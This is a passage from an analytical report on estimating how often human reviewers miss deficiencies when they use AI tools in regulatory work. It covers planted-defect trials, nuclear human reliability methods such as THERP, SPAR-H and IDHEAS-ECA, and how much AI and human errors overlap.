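The hit rate is the share of defects that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean sections in which the reviewer reports a problem. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. In a small trial a reviewer may find every defect, which makes z of the hit rate infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of defects, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

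| Invented result | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tool | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With a tool that makes reviewers more suspicious | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| With a tool that improves detection | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Both tools halve the misses, but one does so by making reviewers more suspicious, without improving their ability to recognise a defect. The regulator might have got the same result by telling its staff to object more readily. Lowering the threshold for objecting could still be worthwhile, because the best threshold depends on how common defects are and how harmful misses are compared with false findings. A regulator that considers a missed deficiency far worse than an unnecessary question to the applicant should want a low threshold.

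The same calculation can show how a tool does harm. On the films the software left unmarked, Alberdi's aided readers recalled 21 percent of the women with cancer and 6 percent of those without, compared with 46 and 12 percent for unaided readers. That puts d′ at about 1.07 without the software and 0.75 with it, while c rises from 0.64 to 1.18. The aided readers seem to have been somewhat worse at recognising these cancers and much more reluctant to act on what they saw. Alberdi and colleagues suspected both problems, with some readers stopping their search early and others noticing an abnormality but taking the missing mark as reassurance.

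### How many planted defects a trial needs

Planting deficiencies is the only practical way to collect enough that the AI misses, because such misses are rare. If a tool misses 5 percent of deficiencies, collecting 30 misses takes about 600 natural deficiencies (30 / 0.05), and someone would first have to find all 600 by other means.

Thirty planted defects is still a small sample. If reviewers missed 15 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for h0 would run from about 0.31 to 0.69. That range includes the weaker tool's break-even value of 0.55, so the analyst could not say whether that tool helps or harms.

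Reviewers who catch every planted defect may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss probability is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. This "rule of three" is common in drug safety, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Reviewers who caught all of 60 AI-missed defects could still have an h0 of 0.05, and they would need to catch 300 without a miss to lower the limit to 0.01.

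Comparing assisted with unaided reviewers takes more data than estimating h0 alone. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.30 to 0.60, a trial needs roughly 40 attempts per condition to find defects that the AI misses. Detecting a rise from 0.35 to 0.50 takes about 170 per condition. Twenty-two reviewers could supply the larger number if each reviewed eight such defects with the tool and eight without it.

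These figures are too optimistic because they assume that every attempt is independent, when a careless reviewer may miss several defects and several reviewers may miss the same obscure defect. The analysis has to allow for both, so the trial will need more attempts. Adding reviewers also can't replace adding defects, because testing a hundred people on the same three defects would reveal little about how often reviewers miss other defects.

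### What can distort the result

A trial with many planted AI errors gives misleading totals unless the analyst corrects for the inflated AI error rate. Suppose the stronger tool misses half of the planted defects but only 10 percent of natural ones. Assisted reviewers would then miss 27.5 percent of the planted defects and unaided reviewers 28 percent, so the tool would appear to make almost no difference. To correct for this, the analyst should take h0 and h1 from the trial and a from a representative set of deficiencies, then put all three into the formula.

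The measured error rate also needs correcting for the mix of easy and difficult defects. In an example by Strigini and colleagues, assisted readers miss 14.3 percent of easy cases and 60.5 percent of difficult ones. They therefore miss 23.5 percent of all cases in a trial where a fifth are difficult, but 18.9 percent in a clinic where a tenth are.

Reweighting can't correct for changes in behaviour. Reviewers who encounter defects on every other page will search harder than they do at work, and those who often see the tool make errors will stop trusting it. Alberdi's team tried to prevent this by making its films resemble those of an earlier trial the readers had taken part in. The software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, about twice the share it had missed in the earlier trial, but four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the share had not changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*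 describes a different method in Dratsch's mammography study, where the first ten suggestions were all correct so that radiologists would come to trust the system.

Showing reviewers ten good suggestions poorly reproduces the effect of a year of good suggestions. A trial held in the month a tool arrives can't measure complacency that takes longer to develop, so a regulator would have to repeat it with new packages, perhaps after six months and again after a year. Reviewers who expect planted defects will also probably check the tool's output more than usual, which would make h0 look too low. Hiding test items in live work avoids this problem but creates others.

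The answer key may be wrong as well. Six experienced readers re-examined Alberdi's 30 cancers, and the team concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six, the aided readers still found fewer cancers than the unaided readers, 61 percent compared with 73 percent. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of hospital quality records in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the people checking the same records.

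Sections without planted defects may still contain real ones. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. If a reviewer finds a real defect that nobody planted, it should not count as a false alarm. Before the team calculates any rates, specialists who don't know which reviewers had the AI tool should therefore judge every finding that doesn't match a planted defect.

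### Trials in code review, writing and nuclear licensing

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran such a trial with computer programs instead of applications. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. A third of the reviews used no AI, and another third started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted issue and told the developers that software had written it.

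Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those working without AI. But both groups found a median of 50 percent of the planted issues, and the additional problems ChatGPT raised tended to be less serious. Starting from ChatGPT's review also saved no time. When the supplied review listed all the planted issues, developers usually reported every one, which suggests an h1 close to zero.

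Tufano and colleagues don't report h0, but their figures allow a rough estimate. ChatGPT's reviews listed 42 percent of the planted issues on average, and developers kept about 89 percent of all the issues it reported. If they kept the planted issues at the same rate, they got about 37 percent of the planted issues from ChatGPT and found another 13 percent themselves. That 13 percent is less than a quarter of the planted issues ChatGPT had missed, so h0 was about 0.78, compared with an unaided miss rate of 0.50 on all issues.

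The estimate mixes averages with medians, and the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been the harder ones. A current model would presumably miss far fewer. Still, other evidence suggests that the developers searched less widely when they had the AI review. Their comments covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unaided developers.

In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a much larger study, 639 participants caught an average of 54 percent of 12 planted errors in AI-assisted writing. The researchers took false positives into account when they compared groups. Several other tests plant errors for AI systems alone, and these can estimate only the miss rate, *a*. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, so *a* ranged from 0.29 to 0.70. Litvak did not measure false findings.

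GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a planted-defect test of nuclear licensing, though without AI. Investigators set up three fictitious companies, leased empty premises and applied to the NRC or state regulators for licences to hold dangerous radioactive material. Two applications failed because officials looked closely during their site visits. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances and the investigators got a licence. They then secured commitments from sellers for enough material to reach a more dangerous category.

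One miss in three attempts is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. But the officials did not know they were being tested, which is an advantage over a laboratory trial. The one miss was also enough for the NRC to begin training officials to examine such applicants more closely.

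## Estimating error probabilities with human reliability methods

A trial with planted defects takes months to prepare, and a regulator may have to decide sooner how its staff can use an AI tool. In the meantime, an analyst can estimate reviewers' error probabilities with the methods the nuclear industry uses for plant operators.

The methods divide tasks differently. THERP, the oldest, lists error probabilities for many small, specific tasks. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk HRA) has only two starting probabilities, which the analyst adjusts with eight factors. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, splits a task into mental functions such as noticing and understanding, and takes its values from a database of human errors.

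The pump-room example can serve as a test case for all three. The AI tool uses an outdated temperature limit and so wrongly states that the room will meet its limit. The failure event is that the reviewer accepts this statement and nobody corrects it before the final safety evaluation. The probability of this event is the part of h0 that comes from wrong statements rather than from silence.

### THERP and its task tables

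A THERP analyst draws the steps of the task as an event tree and takes the probability of failing at each step from Sandia's 1983 handbook. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress and experience, and accounts for dependence between steps and the chance that someone will notice an error in time.

The handbook has tables for misreading a meter, skipping a step in a written procedure and choosing the wrong switch. One table covers checking other people's work, the closest match to reviewing an AI's statement.

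| Kind of check | Probability of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Routine check with written materials | 0.1 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check with active participation, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |

Each value has an error factor of 5, so the plausible range for 0.1 runs from 0.02 to 0.5.

Suppose the reviewer works through a long checklist with boxes to tick, for which the handbook gives a 0.003 chance of skipping an item. The reviewer then compares the tool's statement with the page it cites, a routine check with written materials. The task fails if either step fails:

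1 − (1 − 0.003) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.10

A reviewer who instead recalculated the margin from the plant's current documents would arguably be participating actively. The second value would then be 0.01 and the result 0.013, about an eighth as high. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, the handbook doubles the values for step-by-step tasks, which raises the value for the routine check to 0.20.

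An agency could already conclude from this that recalculating a figure protects against error much better than comparing it with a citation. But the checkers in the handbook mostly look at valves, switches, tags and lists. The handbook was not written for a fluent paragraph that cites a genuine but outdated document, where comparing the statement with the document would confirm the error.

Applying old values in new settings is a familiar problem with THERP. Skogstad and colleagues point out that analysts still use its numbers in many industries and with technology that no control room had in 1983.

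### SPAR-H and its correction for several bad conditions

SPAR-H divides human activity into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis means working out what is going on and what to do about it, which includes deciding whether to believe a statement about a safety margin. The method assigns a starting error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action.

The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes the computer interface), fitness for duty, and work processes. A normal rating multiplies the starting value by 1, a bad rating by more than 1, and a good rating usually by less than 1.

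In the pump-room case, the analyst might rate complexity as moderate (2) because the reviewer has to compare several documents, and the interface as poor (10) because the tool shows the old limit without its date. The analyst might also rate work processes as poor (2) if the branch has no agreed way to verify figures. The combined multiplier M is then 2 × 10 × 2 = 40, and simple multiplication gives an error probability of 0.01 × 40 = 0.40.

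With three or more adverse factors, however, SPAR-H uses a correction:

HEP = base × M / [base × (M − 1) + 1]

Here that is 0.40 / 1.39, or about 0.29.

Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* that the method needs an adjustment because the uncorrected product can exceed 1. If the analyst rated the interface as misleading (50) instead of poor, M would be 200 and the product would be 2, which the adjustment reduces to 0.67. In effect, the adjusted formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base value of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and a multiplier of 40 changes them to 40 to 99.

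The same ratings also give an estimate of h. A reviewer without the tool has the same documents and weak procedures but no misleading display, so M is 4 and the estimate is 0.04. On these ratings, a wrong statement from the tool makes the reviewer about seven times as likely to miss the problem.

Part of that result comes from multiplying the factors. Baweja's team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods about why most methods do this, and they mostly cited historical convention. Experiments that combined two bad conditions, such as heat and noise, have generally found that the effects add, with few signs of a stronger combined effect. If an analyst added the effects of the same three ratings, the multiplier would be 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 12, and the HEP would be 0.12 instead of 0.29. The experiments covered few combinations, and most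 of the developers believed that the factors influence one another, so it is still unclear how the factors should be combined.

### IDHEAS-ECA and its two parts

The NRC manual *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) sets out eight steps. The analyst first writes a narrative of the scenario, defines the failure, and identifies the critical tasks, those whose failure makes the whole action fail. The analyst then identifies the mental functions each critical task needs and the conditions that make those functions harder to perform. Finally, the analyst calculates the probability of failure from mistakes and from running out of time, combines the two, and examines the uncertainties.

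There are five functions:

- detection, or noticing cues and gathering information
- understanding, or making sense of that information
- decision-making
- action execution, or carrying out the decision
- coordination between teams

Twenty factors describe the conditions, and each has a list of specific attributes with a number attached. Three of the factors set the base probability that a function fails. They are familiarity with the scenario, the availability and reliability of information, and task complexity. The other 17, which include training, procedures and the interface, have weights (w) that raise this base:

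P(function fails) = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

Re is a recovery factor, which stays at 1 unless the analyst can show how someone would notice and correct the error. The weights add, so two conditions with a weight of 2 triple the base where SPAR-H would quadruple it. The cognitive part, Pc, is the probability that at least one function fails, and the time part, Pt, is the probability that the work takes longer than the time available:

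Pc = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

In the pump-room case, the reviewer has to find the current temperature limit, and nothing points to it. The base value for detection is 0.05 when people have to search actively without obvious cues. The reviewer then has to realise that the current limit overrides the tool's figure. The base value for understanding is 0.3 when key information is misleading. The analyst can leave out the other functions, since a reviewer who understands the problem would send the applicant a routine question.

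Pc = 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335

If the reviewer also feels pressed for time, both functions get a weight of 2 and Pc rises to 0.64.

The time part, by contrast, assumes that people work at their normal pace. Suppose half of all reviewers would finish the check within four hours and the schedule allows six. The manual suggests a lognormal distribution for the time required, with a spread (shape parameter) of 0.28, which researchers derived from control-room actions. Pt is then about 0.07, and the overall HEP is 0.38.

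The time reviewers take probably varies more than it does for control-room crews, who all follow the same practised procedure. Doubling the spread raises Pt to 0.23 and the HEP to 0.49. A regulator can treat Pt separately, because it falls with more time but not with better understanding.

IDHEAS-ECA can also supply the other reviewer probabilities. Without the tool, the reviewer still has to search for the limit, so the error probability for detection is 0.05. Nothing misleads the reviewer, so the error probability for understanding is 0.001, the lowest value in the tables for that function, and h is 0.051. If the tool correctly reports the problem, detection also drops to its lowest value, 0.0001, and h1 is about 0.001. The analyst now has all three reviewer values, apart from the time part, without having tested anyone.

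If the tool makes a statement about every margin, the formula for the assisted miss rate implies that the tool reduces misses as long as it is wrong about fewer than 15 percent of the margins that the plant fails to meet. A trial of the tool alone could show whether it meets that target, and would be much cheaper than a trial with reviewers.

For comparison, in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, Hunter, Pan and colleagues applied the method to the kind of task it was designed for. In this task, operators who have lost the normal means of cooling the reactor through its steam generators must inject water and open relief valves. Pc was 0.004 and Pt was 0.0005, giving an HEP of about 0.004, compared with 0.02 in the NRC's existing models. Hunter and colleagues published the example because the agency is considering moving from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA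 for assessing events and faulty equipment at plants.

Those operators train for the scenario, and several instruments show them what is wrong. The reviewer in the pump-room case has neither advantage, so an estimate nearly a hundred times as high is reasonable.

### Where to put the AI in the analysis

None of the three methods has a category for wrong advice from an AI tool, so the analyst has to choose the nearest one. Skogstad and colleagues suggest the interface, since many methods already count software there; complexity; or training, if the question is whether people know how to deal with the system. They also suggest teamwork, in case people start to treat the AI more like a colleague. That seemed to them like science fiction in 2024, but it seems more plausible for a chatbot that drafts, answers questions and explains its choices.

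The table shows how much this choice changes the estimate. In each row, the analyst accounts for the misleading statement in a single way and treats everything else as normal. The IDHEAS-ECA figures include the 0.05 for the search but exclude the time part. SPAR-H has no teamwork factor, so the analyst uses its work processes factor, which covers communication.

| Treated as | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA |
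|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no allowance for the AI) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Interface | 0.10 (poor) or 0.50 (misleading) | 0.06 (inconsistent interpretation of displays) |
| Complexity | 0.02 (moderate) or 0.05 (high) | 0.15 (conflicting information) |
| Training | 0.10 (low) | 0.06 (not trained to seek confirmation) or 0.70 (not trained in how the source can fail) |
| Teamwork | 0.02 (poor work processes) | 0.10 (inadequate team) |
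| Unreliable information | no such factor | 0.34 (misleading key information) |

The SPAR-H estimates differ by a factor of 25 and the IDHEAS-ECA estimates by a factor of about 12, although the reviewer, the tool and the error are the same in every estimate.

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. The NRC tells analysts to assess the three base factors first and not to count the same difficulty again under another heading. An analyst who follows that advice would start with unreliable information and get 0.34, or perhaps choose conflicting information and get 0.15. Analysts using SPAR-H have less guidance. A misleading statement on a screen fits "misleading" better than "poor", but the SPAR-H category describes instruments that give false readings, and a reviewer can question a chatbot, unlike a gauge.

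Combining entries can be worse than choosing the wrong one. IDHEAS-ECA has a procedures entry that describes automation bias fairly well, for cases where data may mislead and there is no guidance to seek confirmation. Its weight for understanding is 30. If an analyst multiplied the 0.3 for misleading information by this weight, the result would be 9, and the formula has no correction like SPAR-H's. The analyst would have to cap the probability at 1, which would mean that every reviewer fails.

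The coding also changes how accurate the tool must be to reduce misses. The tool must be wrong about fewer than 7 percent of the unmet margins if the analyst blames poor training in how the source can fail, but it could be wrong about 90 percent of them and still help if the analyst blames the interface. A regulator should therefore ask to see the estimate under every plausible coding and distrust any conclusion that holds under only one of them.

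### Values from control rooms

The most basic objection is that most of these numbers describe control-room operators, not reviewers. Baweja and colleagues note that the SPAR-H developers calibrated their starting values against THERP and a related method, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is weak evidence that either is right. IDHEAS-ECA draws on broader evidence, but the NRC gave most weight to operating data from nuclear plants and least to laboratory experiments with students. That weighting is sensible for control rooms, but applied to automation bias it would discount much of the best evidence, including Skitka's.

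The estimates for the pump-room case also look low compared with the experimental results. THERP's routine check gave 0.10 and the main examples for the other two methods gave about 0.3, whereas h0 was about 0.58 for Bertović's trainees and 0.66 for Chanda's physicians. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be a proper test, but an analyst should at least not assume that the handbook values are conservative.

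Many of the IDHEAS-ECA weights have no error rates behind them. Where the research showed that a condition harms performance but gave no figures, the NRC entered 1.1 as a placeholder. Where there were figures that it could not convert into error rates, it entered 1.2. All six of the staffing conditions have a weight of 1.1, including one for a decision-maker who lacks the necessary knowledge. For an agency that has lost many of its senior staff, this is an important question, and the table has no real answer to it. (An entry under training gives inexperienced operators a weight of 3.)

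The tables give two very different weights for omitting a second review. The staffing table lists the lack of an independent reviewer, with the placeholder weight of 1.1. The work-process table lists missing or ineffective peer-checking, which is nearly the same condition, with a weight of 10 for detection. Multiplying the 0.05 error probability for the search by these weights gives 0.055 and 0.50. An agency deciding whether it could safely drop a second review could reach opposite conclusions depending on which entry it used.

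The lowest values in the tables already include the effect of a team's peer-checking and supervision. An analyst who starts from them and then lowers the estimate further for the branch chief's review may be counting the same protection twice. The NRC warns about this. It offers no standard values for the recovery factor because it has not studied recovery thoroughly enough.

A tool's failure to report a problem is harder to represent than a wrong statement. If the tool reports nothing about the pump room, IDHEAS-ECA assigns the reviewer's unprompted search the same 0.05 as it would without the tool, which amounts to assuming that omission errors do not exist. The one interface entry about dividing work between people and automation applies only to carrying out actions. An analyst could use the entry for people who do not verify their own work, which has a weight of 10 for detection, but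 h0 would then rise to 0.50. The tables have no intermediate entry for a reviewer who still searches, but less.

### Systems and jobs that change

Skogstad and colleagues describe three challenges in applying HRA to work with AI. One is finding a place for AI in the calculation. Better tables would not fully solve this, because nobody can fully predict how a model with billions of parameters will behave, and it may produce kinds of error that no analyst has thought of. The analysis also goes out of date if the system keeps learning. Even if the NRC's chatbot does not learn from its users, a new version of the underlying model could make the analysis outdated by changing how often the chatbot is wrong and how convincing it is.

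Their second challenge is that AI changes the person's job. They expect people in hazardous industries to stay "in the loop" for now, either making decisions or handling exceptions. But complacency and fading skills could gradually take people out of the loop without anyone deciding to remove them. HRA methods work well for ordinary supervision, but analysts can easily overestimate how well someone who almost never has to intervene will do when they suddenly must.

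The third challenge is indirect effects. A tool can change how many people an organisation employs, what training they need and their profession's standing. Skogstad and colleagues cite research in which new technology eroded the role of traditional seamanship and created several safety problems. A regulator might likewise find it harder to recruit specialists if the job became mostly approving a chatbot's drafts. No multiplier covers this effect, which would take years to change the number of misses.

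They doubt that static methods are the best answer and point to dynamic ones, which simulate how a person's performance changes as events unfold. These simulations cover accidents that last minutes or hours, so analysts would have to adapt them to model trust that builds up over a year. An easier step is to repeat the static estimate whenever the model, the prompts or the staffing changes.

### Disagreement between analysts

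HRA results were inconsistent long before AI. Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022) explain in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* that different analysts can get significantly different results from the same method, and that the same analysts can get different results from different methods. Such differences could change the NRC's decision about how serious an inspection finding is. In 2006 the commissioners asked for either a single method or guidance on which method to use, and this request eventually led to the IDHEAS family of methods.

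In 2014 and 2016, the NRC published two large benchmark studies that compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in simulators. According to the NRC, such studies have shown that much of the disagreement among analysts arises before any calculation, when they describe the task and decide what makes it difficult. The coding table above shows the same problem on a small scale, since each row uses the formula correctly and the results differ because of judgments about the task.

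Hunter and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their control-room example. Four plants' time estimates for nearly identical steps ranged from 2 to 8 minutes. Using a somewhat wider uncertainty range for that time raised Pt from 0.0005 to 0.02, which would make the overall HEP about six times as high. Most of Pc came from a judgement that operators would face a few competing signals, and the guidance was not yet clear on how to count them. If estimates are this uncertain for a well-known action with a written procedure, they will be more uncertain for document review.

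Franklin and colleagues report that NRC staff who have applied IDHEAS-ECA to plant events concluded that it considerably reduced the differences between analysts. This is encouraging, but the NRC developed the method. In a 2019 workshop, six analysts used the software to calculate human error probabilities for emergency equipment. They skipped the initial analysis of the scenario and tasks, where most of the disagreement arises, and the NRC says the exercise neither verified nor validated the method.

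An agency could limit the problem by having two or three analysts describe the review task separately, then compare their descriptions before anyone looks up an error probability. It would learn more from discussing where the descriptions differ, such as whether reviewers actually open the cited document, than from averaging the analysts' human error probabilities.

### Better values for AI-assisted work

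Defenders of the newer methods can reasonably answer the complaint about control rooms by noting that IDHEAS-ECA describes mental functions, such as detecting and understanding, that people use in an office as well as at a control panel. The NRC calls the method technology-neutral and intends it for uses as different as spent fuel handling and nuclear medicine. Franklin and colleagues applied it to fuel facility workers who must notice a release of hazardous material and leave at once. The method let them account for differences between taking this action in a confined space, in a large space and outdoors.

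This shows that the structure can be used in a new setting, but not whether the numbers can. A reviewer with a 500-page application is also much less like a control-room operator than a worker fleeing a chemical release is.

The structure also allows new numbers to be added. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes the database behind the method. The database has 27 tables, one for each of the 20 factors and seven for matters such as combined effects, dependence, recovery and the time people need. The data come from nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, published experiments and expert judgement, and the NRC intends to keep adding to them.

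Researchers could therefore add an attribute for incorrect automated advice, with separate values for silence and for wrong statements. The experiments with pilots, weld inspectors and physicians would supply the first values, but even a small trial by the regulator itself would be a better source. Adding this attribute would come close to what Skogstad and colleagues consider the ideal solution within static HRA, which is to create new task types and factors for AI.

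Until then, an agency could ask experts directly. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007) compares SPAR-H with ATHEANA, which has no table of standard values. ATHEANA analysts look for "error-forcing contexts", situations in which operators would believe that the wrong action is the right one, and a panel of experts then estimates how likely an error is in that context. A genuine citation that supports an outdated limit is a good example of such a context. But few experts have seen enough AI-assisted reviews to give well-founded estimates.

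Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to combine a rough estimate with a small amount of data. They express the initial estimate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it as results come in. The NRC already does this for equipment failures and recommends it for future versions of the IDHEAS values.

Suppose an analyst starts with the IDHEAS-ECA estimate of about one in three and decides that it deserves as much weight as six observations, two of them misses. This prior is vague, with a 95 percent range from about 0.05 to 0.72. The regulator then runs a small trial in which reviewers accept 12 of 20 wrong statements from the tool. The updated estimate is:

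(2 + 12) / (6 + 20) = 0.54

The range narrows to about 0.35 to 0.72. An analyst who trusted the tables more might have given the prior the weight of 60 observations, 20 of them misses. The result would then be 32 / 80 = 0.40, and the trial would have much less influence on it. A weight of six is easier to defend than 60 because the table estimates vary so widely with the coding.

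## Calculating how far AI and human errors overlap

An analyst has to know how often the reviewer and the AI tool miss the same deficiencies to work out how many get past both. Multiplying their separate miss rates is the simplest calculation, but it usually makes the review look safer than it is.

### Why multiplying is too optimistic

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responds to a test of how well AI models spot hazards in scientific laboratories. The researchers behind the test had judged the models unsafe to use because none passed 70 percent accuracy. Radpour objects that such a tool can still help a person, because the two fail in different ways. A model doesn't get tired, for example. If a person finds 80 percent of the hazards and the AI finds 70 percent, the share that both miss is:

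0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

A tired night-shift worker who finds only half the hazards would benefit even more, with misses falling from 50 to 15 percent.

Radpour is right that a tool's score alone does not settle whether it is safe to use. But the 6 percent figure depends on the assumptions that the person acts on every correct warning and that the errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a hazard when the AI has missed it too. Radpour accepts that both assumptions can fail and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but argues that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. The experiments on automation bias are evidence against this. Skitka's monitor and the mammography software only advised, yet people using them missed more of what the aid had missed than people working without it.

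Independence can fail even if the tool has no influence on the reviewer, because some deficiencies are hard for both. Suppose a fifth of deficiencies are hard:

| Deficiencies | Share | AI misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| All | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the two error rates gives the right answer within each of the first two rows. In the last row it would give 0.06, but the true figure is the weighted average of the first two rows, 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.10. The statistician R. G. Easterling set out this way of averaging over conditions in an appendix to the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook published by the NRC. The draft describes full independence between a worker and the person who checks the work as "most unusual".

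### THERP's five levels of dependence

THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. N is the probability that the second person fails when the first task doesn't affect them, and P is the probability that they fail after the first person has failed. In an AI-assisted review, the AI takes the place of the first person, so N corresponds to h and P to h0. The handbook covers only people, so this extends the method.

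The table applies the five equations to Radpour's example, with N = 0.20 and an AI that misses 30 percent. It keeps the assumption that the reviewer acts on every correct flag.

| Dependence | Equation for P | P | Both miss (0.30 × P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.072 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.094 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
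| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With complete dependence, the reviewer finds only what the AI flags, so the assisted review misses 30 percent of deficiencies, the same as the AI alone. The reviewer alone would miss 20 percent. The tool stops helping once P exceeds 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

With high dependence, P is the same as for the weaker of the two hypothetical tools compared earlier. That tool was slightly harmful because reviewers also overlooked some of its correct flags.

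Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that assuming complete dependence can break the laws of probability. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. If reviewers miss 20 percent of deficiencies overall, the AI and the reviewer can't both miss the same 30 percent.

THERP can be defended on the grounds that N describes the second task in isolation, and the reviewer's actual miss rate may be higher once the AI is involved. But an analyst can still use the objection as a test. Shared difficulty alone cannot raise the joint miss rate above 0.20, so if a trial found a higher rate, the tool must have made the reviewers worse.

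The positions of the three middle levels were a matter of judgement. The draft handbook describes an earlier scheme that put them at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of the distance between N and 1. This scheme was dropped because it placed low dependence too far from independence. For two tasks that each fail once in 100 attempts, low dependence made a double failure 25 times as likely as it would be if the tasks were independent. The handbook settled on roughly 5, 15 and 50 percent as interim values and advised analysts to use real data wherever they had any.

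For a reviewer with N = 0.20 and high dependence, the discarded scheme would give a joint miss rate of 0.24, meaning the tool does harm, whereas the retained scheme gives 0.18, meaning it helps slightly.

### One equation and a way to measure dependence

The five equations are a single equation with different values of d, the degree of dependence:

P = N + d × (1 − N)

Setting d to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 gives the five levels. Nothing restricts d to those values, so an analyst with data can solve for it:

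d = (P − N) / (1 − N)

Suppose unaided reviewers miss 20 percent of deficiencies, and reviewers with the tool miss 50 percent of those it failed to flag. Then d = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, between moderate and high. If both rates come from the same deficiencies, d is the share of the deficiencies reviewers would have found on their own that they miss with the tool.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, derive a version that works directly from counts. If the first task failed w times and both tasks failed m times, then:

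d = (m − w × N) / (w × (1 − N))

They tried it on student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates of d ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, a much wider spread than a single level could represent. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the two estimates of 1.00 comes from a single trial in which a student failed both actions. They also had to assume a value for N, because they expected every action in the experiment to be affected by earlier ones. They used SPAR-H's value of 0.001.

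In the simulator, the same student performed both actions, so applying the formula to an AI tool and a reviewer extends it further, though the arithmetic doesn't change. Suppose the tool misses 40 planted defects, the reviewers miss 20 of those, and N is 0.20. Then d = (20 − 8) / 32 = 0.375 again. The 95 percent confidence interval for 20 misses in 40 runs from about 0.34 to 0.66, so d could be from 0.17 to 0.58, and this tool stops helping at almost exactly the top of that range.

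As with h0, d measures reliance alone only if N comes from unaided reviewers working on the same deficiencies. Otherwise, d also includes shared difficulty.

Four of the experiments described earlier have such a baseline:

| Experiment | Missed without the aid (N) | Missed with the aid (P) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, events the monitor did not announce | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Chanda and colleagues, questions CORA got wrong | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
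| Eye-tracking study, cancers the AI missed | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, cancers the software did not mark | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The tasks are very different, and P ranges from 1.4 to 14 times N, but d stays between 0.35 and 0.54. This suggests that d may carry over to new tasks better than the ratio of the two miss rates does. Easterling proposed an alternative that multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed factor, but it fits these experiments less well than d because the factor would have to range from about 2 to 22.

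Four results are too few to establish a constant, and Alberdi's readers were not randomly assigned. Wrong instructions may also create more dependence than silence does, since d was about 0.65 when Skitka's monitor gave wrong instructions.

Still, as a rough estimate for Radpour's example, a d between 0.35 and 0.54 means that the person and the AI together would miss about 14 to 19 percent of hazards. That is two to three times the 6 percent found by multiplying their separate miss rates, and not far below the 20 percent that the person would miss alone. A tool that finds 70 percent of deficiencies may therefore add very little to a fairly good reviewer who relies on it.

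### What makes the errors overlap

One cause of overlap is that reviewers see the AI's answer first, and may then search less or anchor on it. All four experiments except Chanda's used this order. If reviewers record their own findings before opening the tool's output, any overlap in those findings has another cause.

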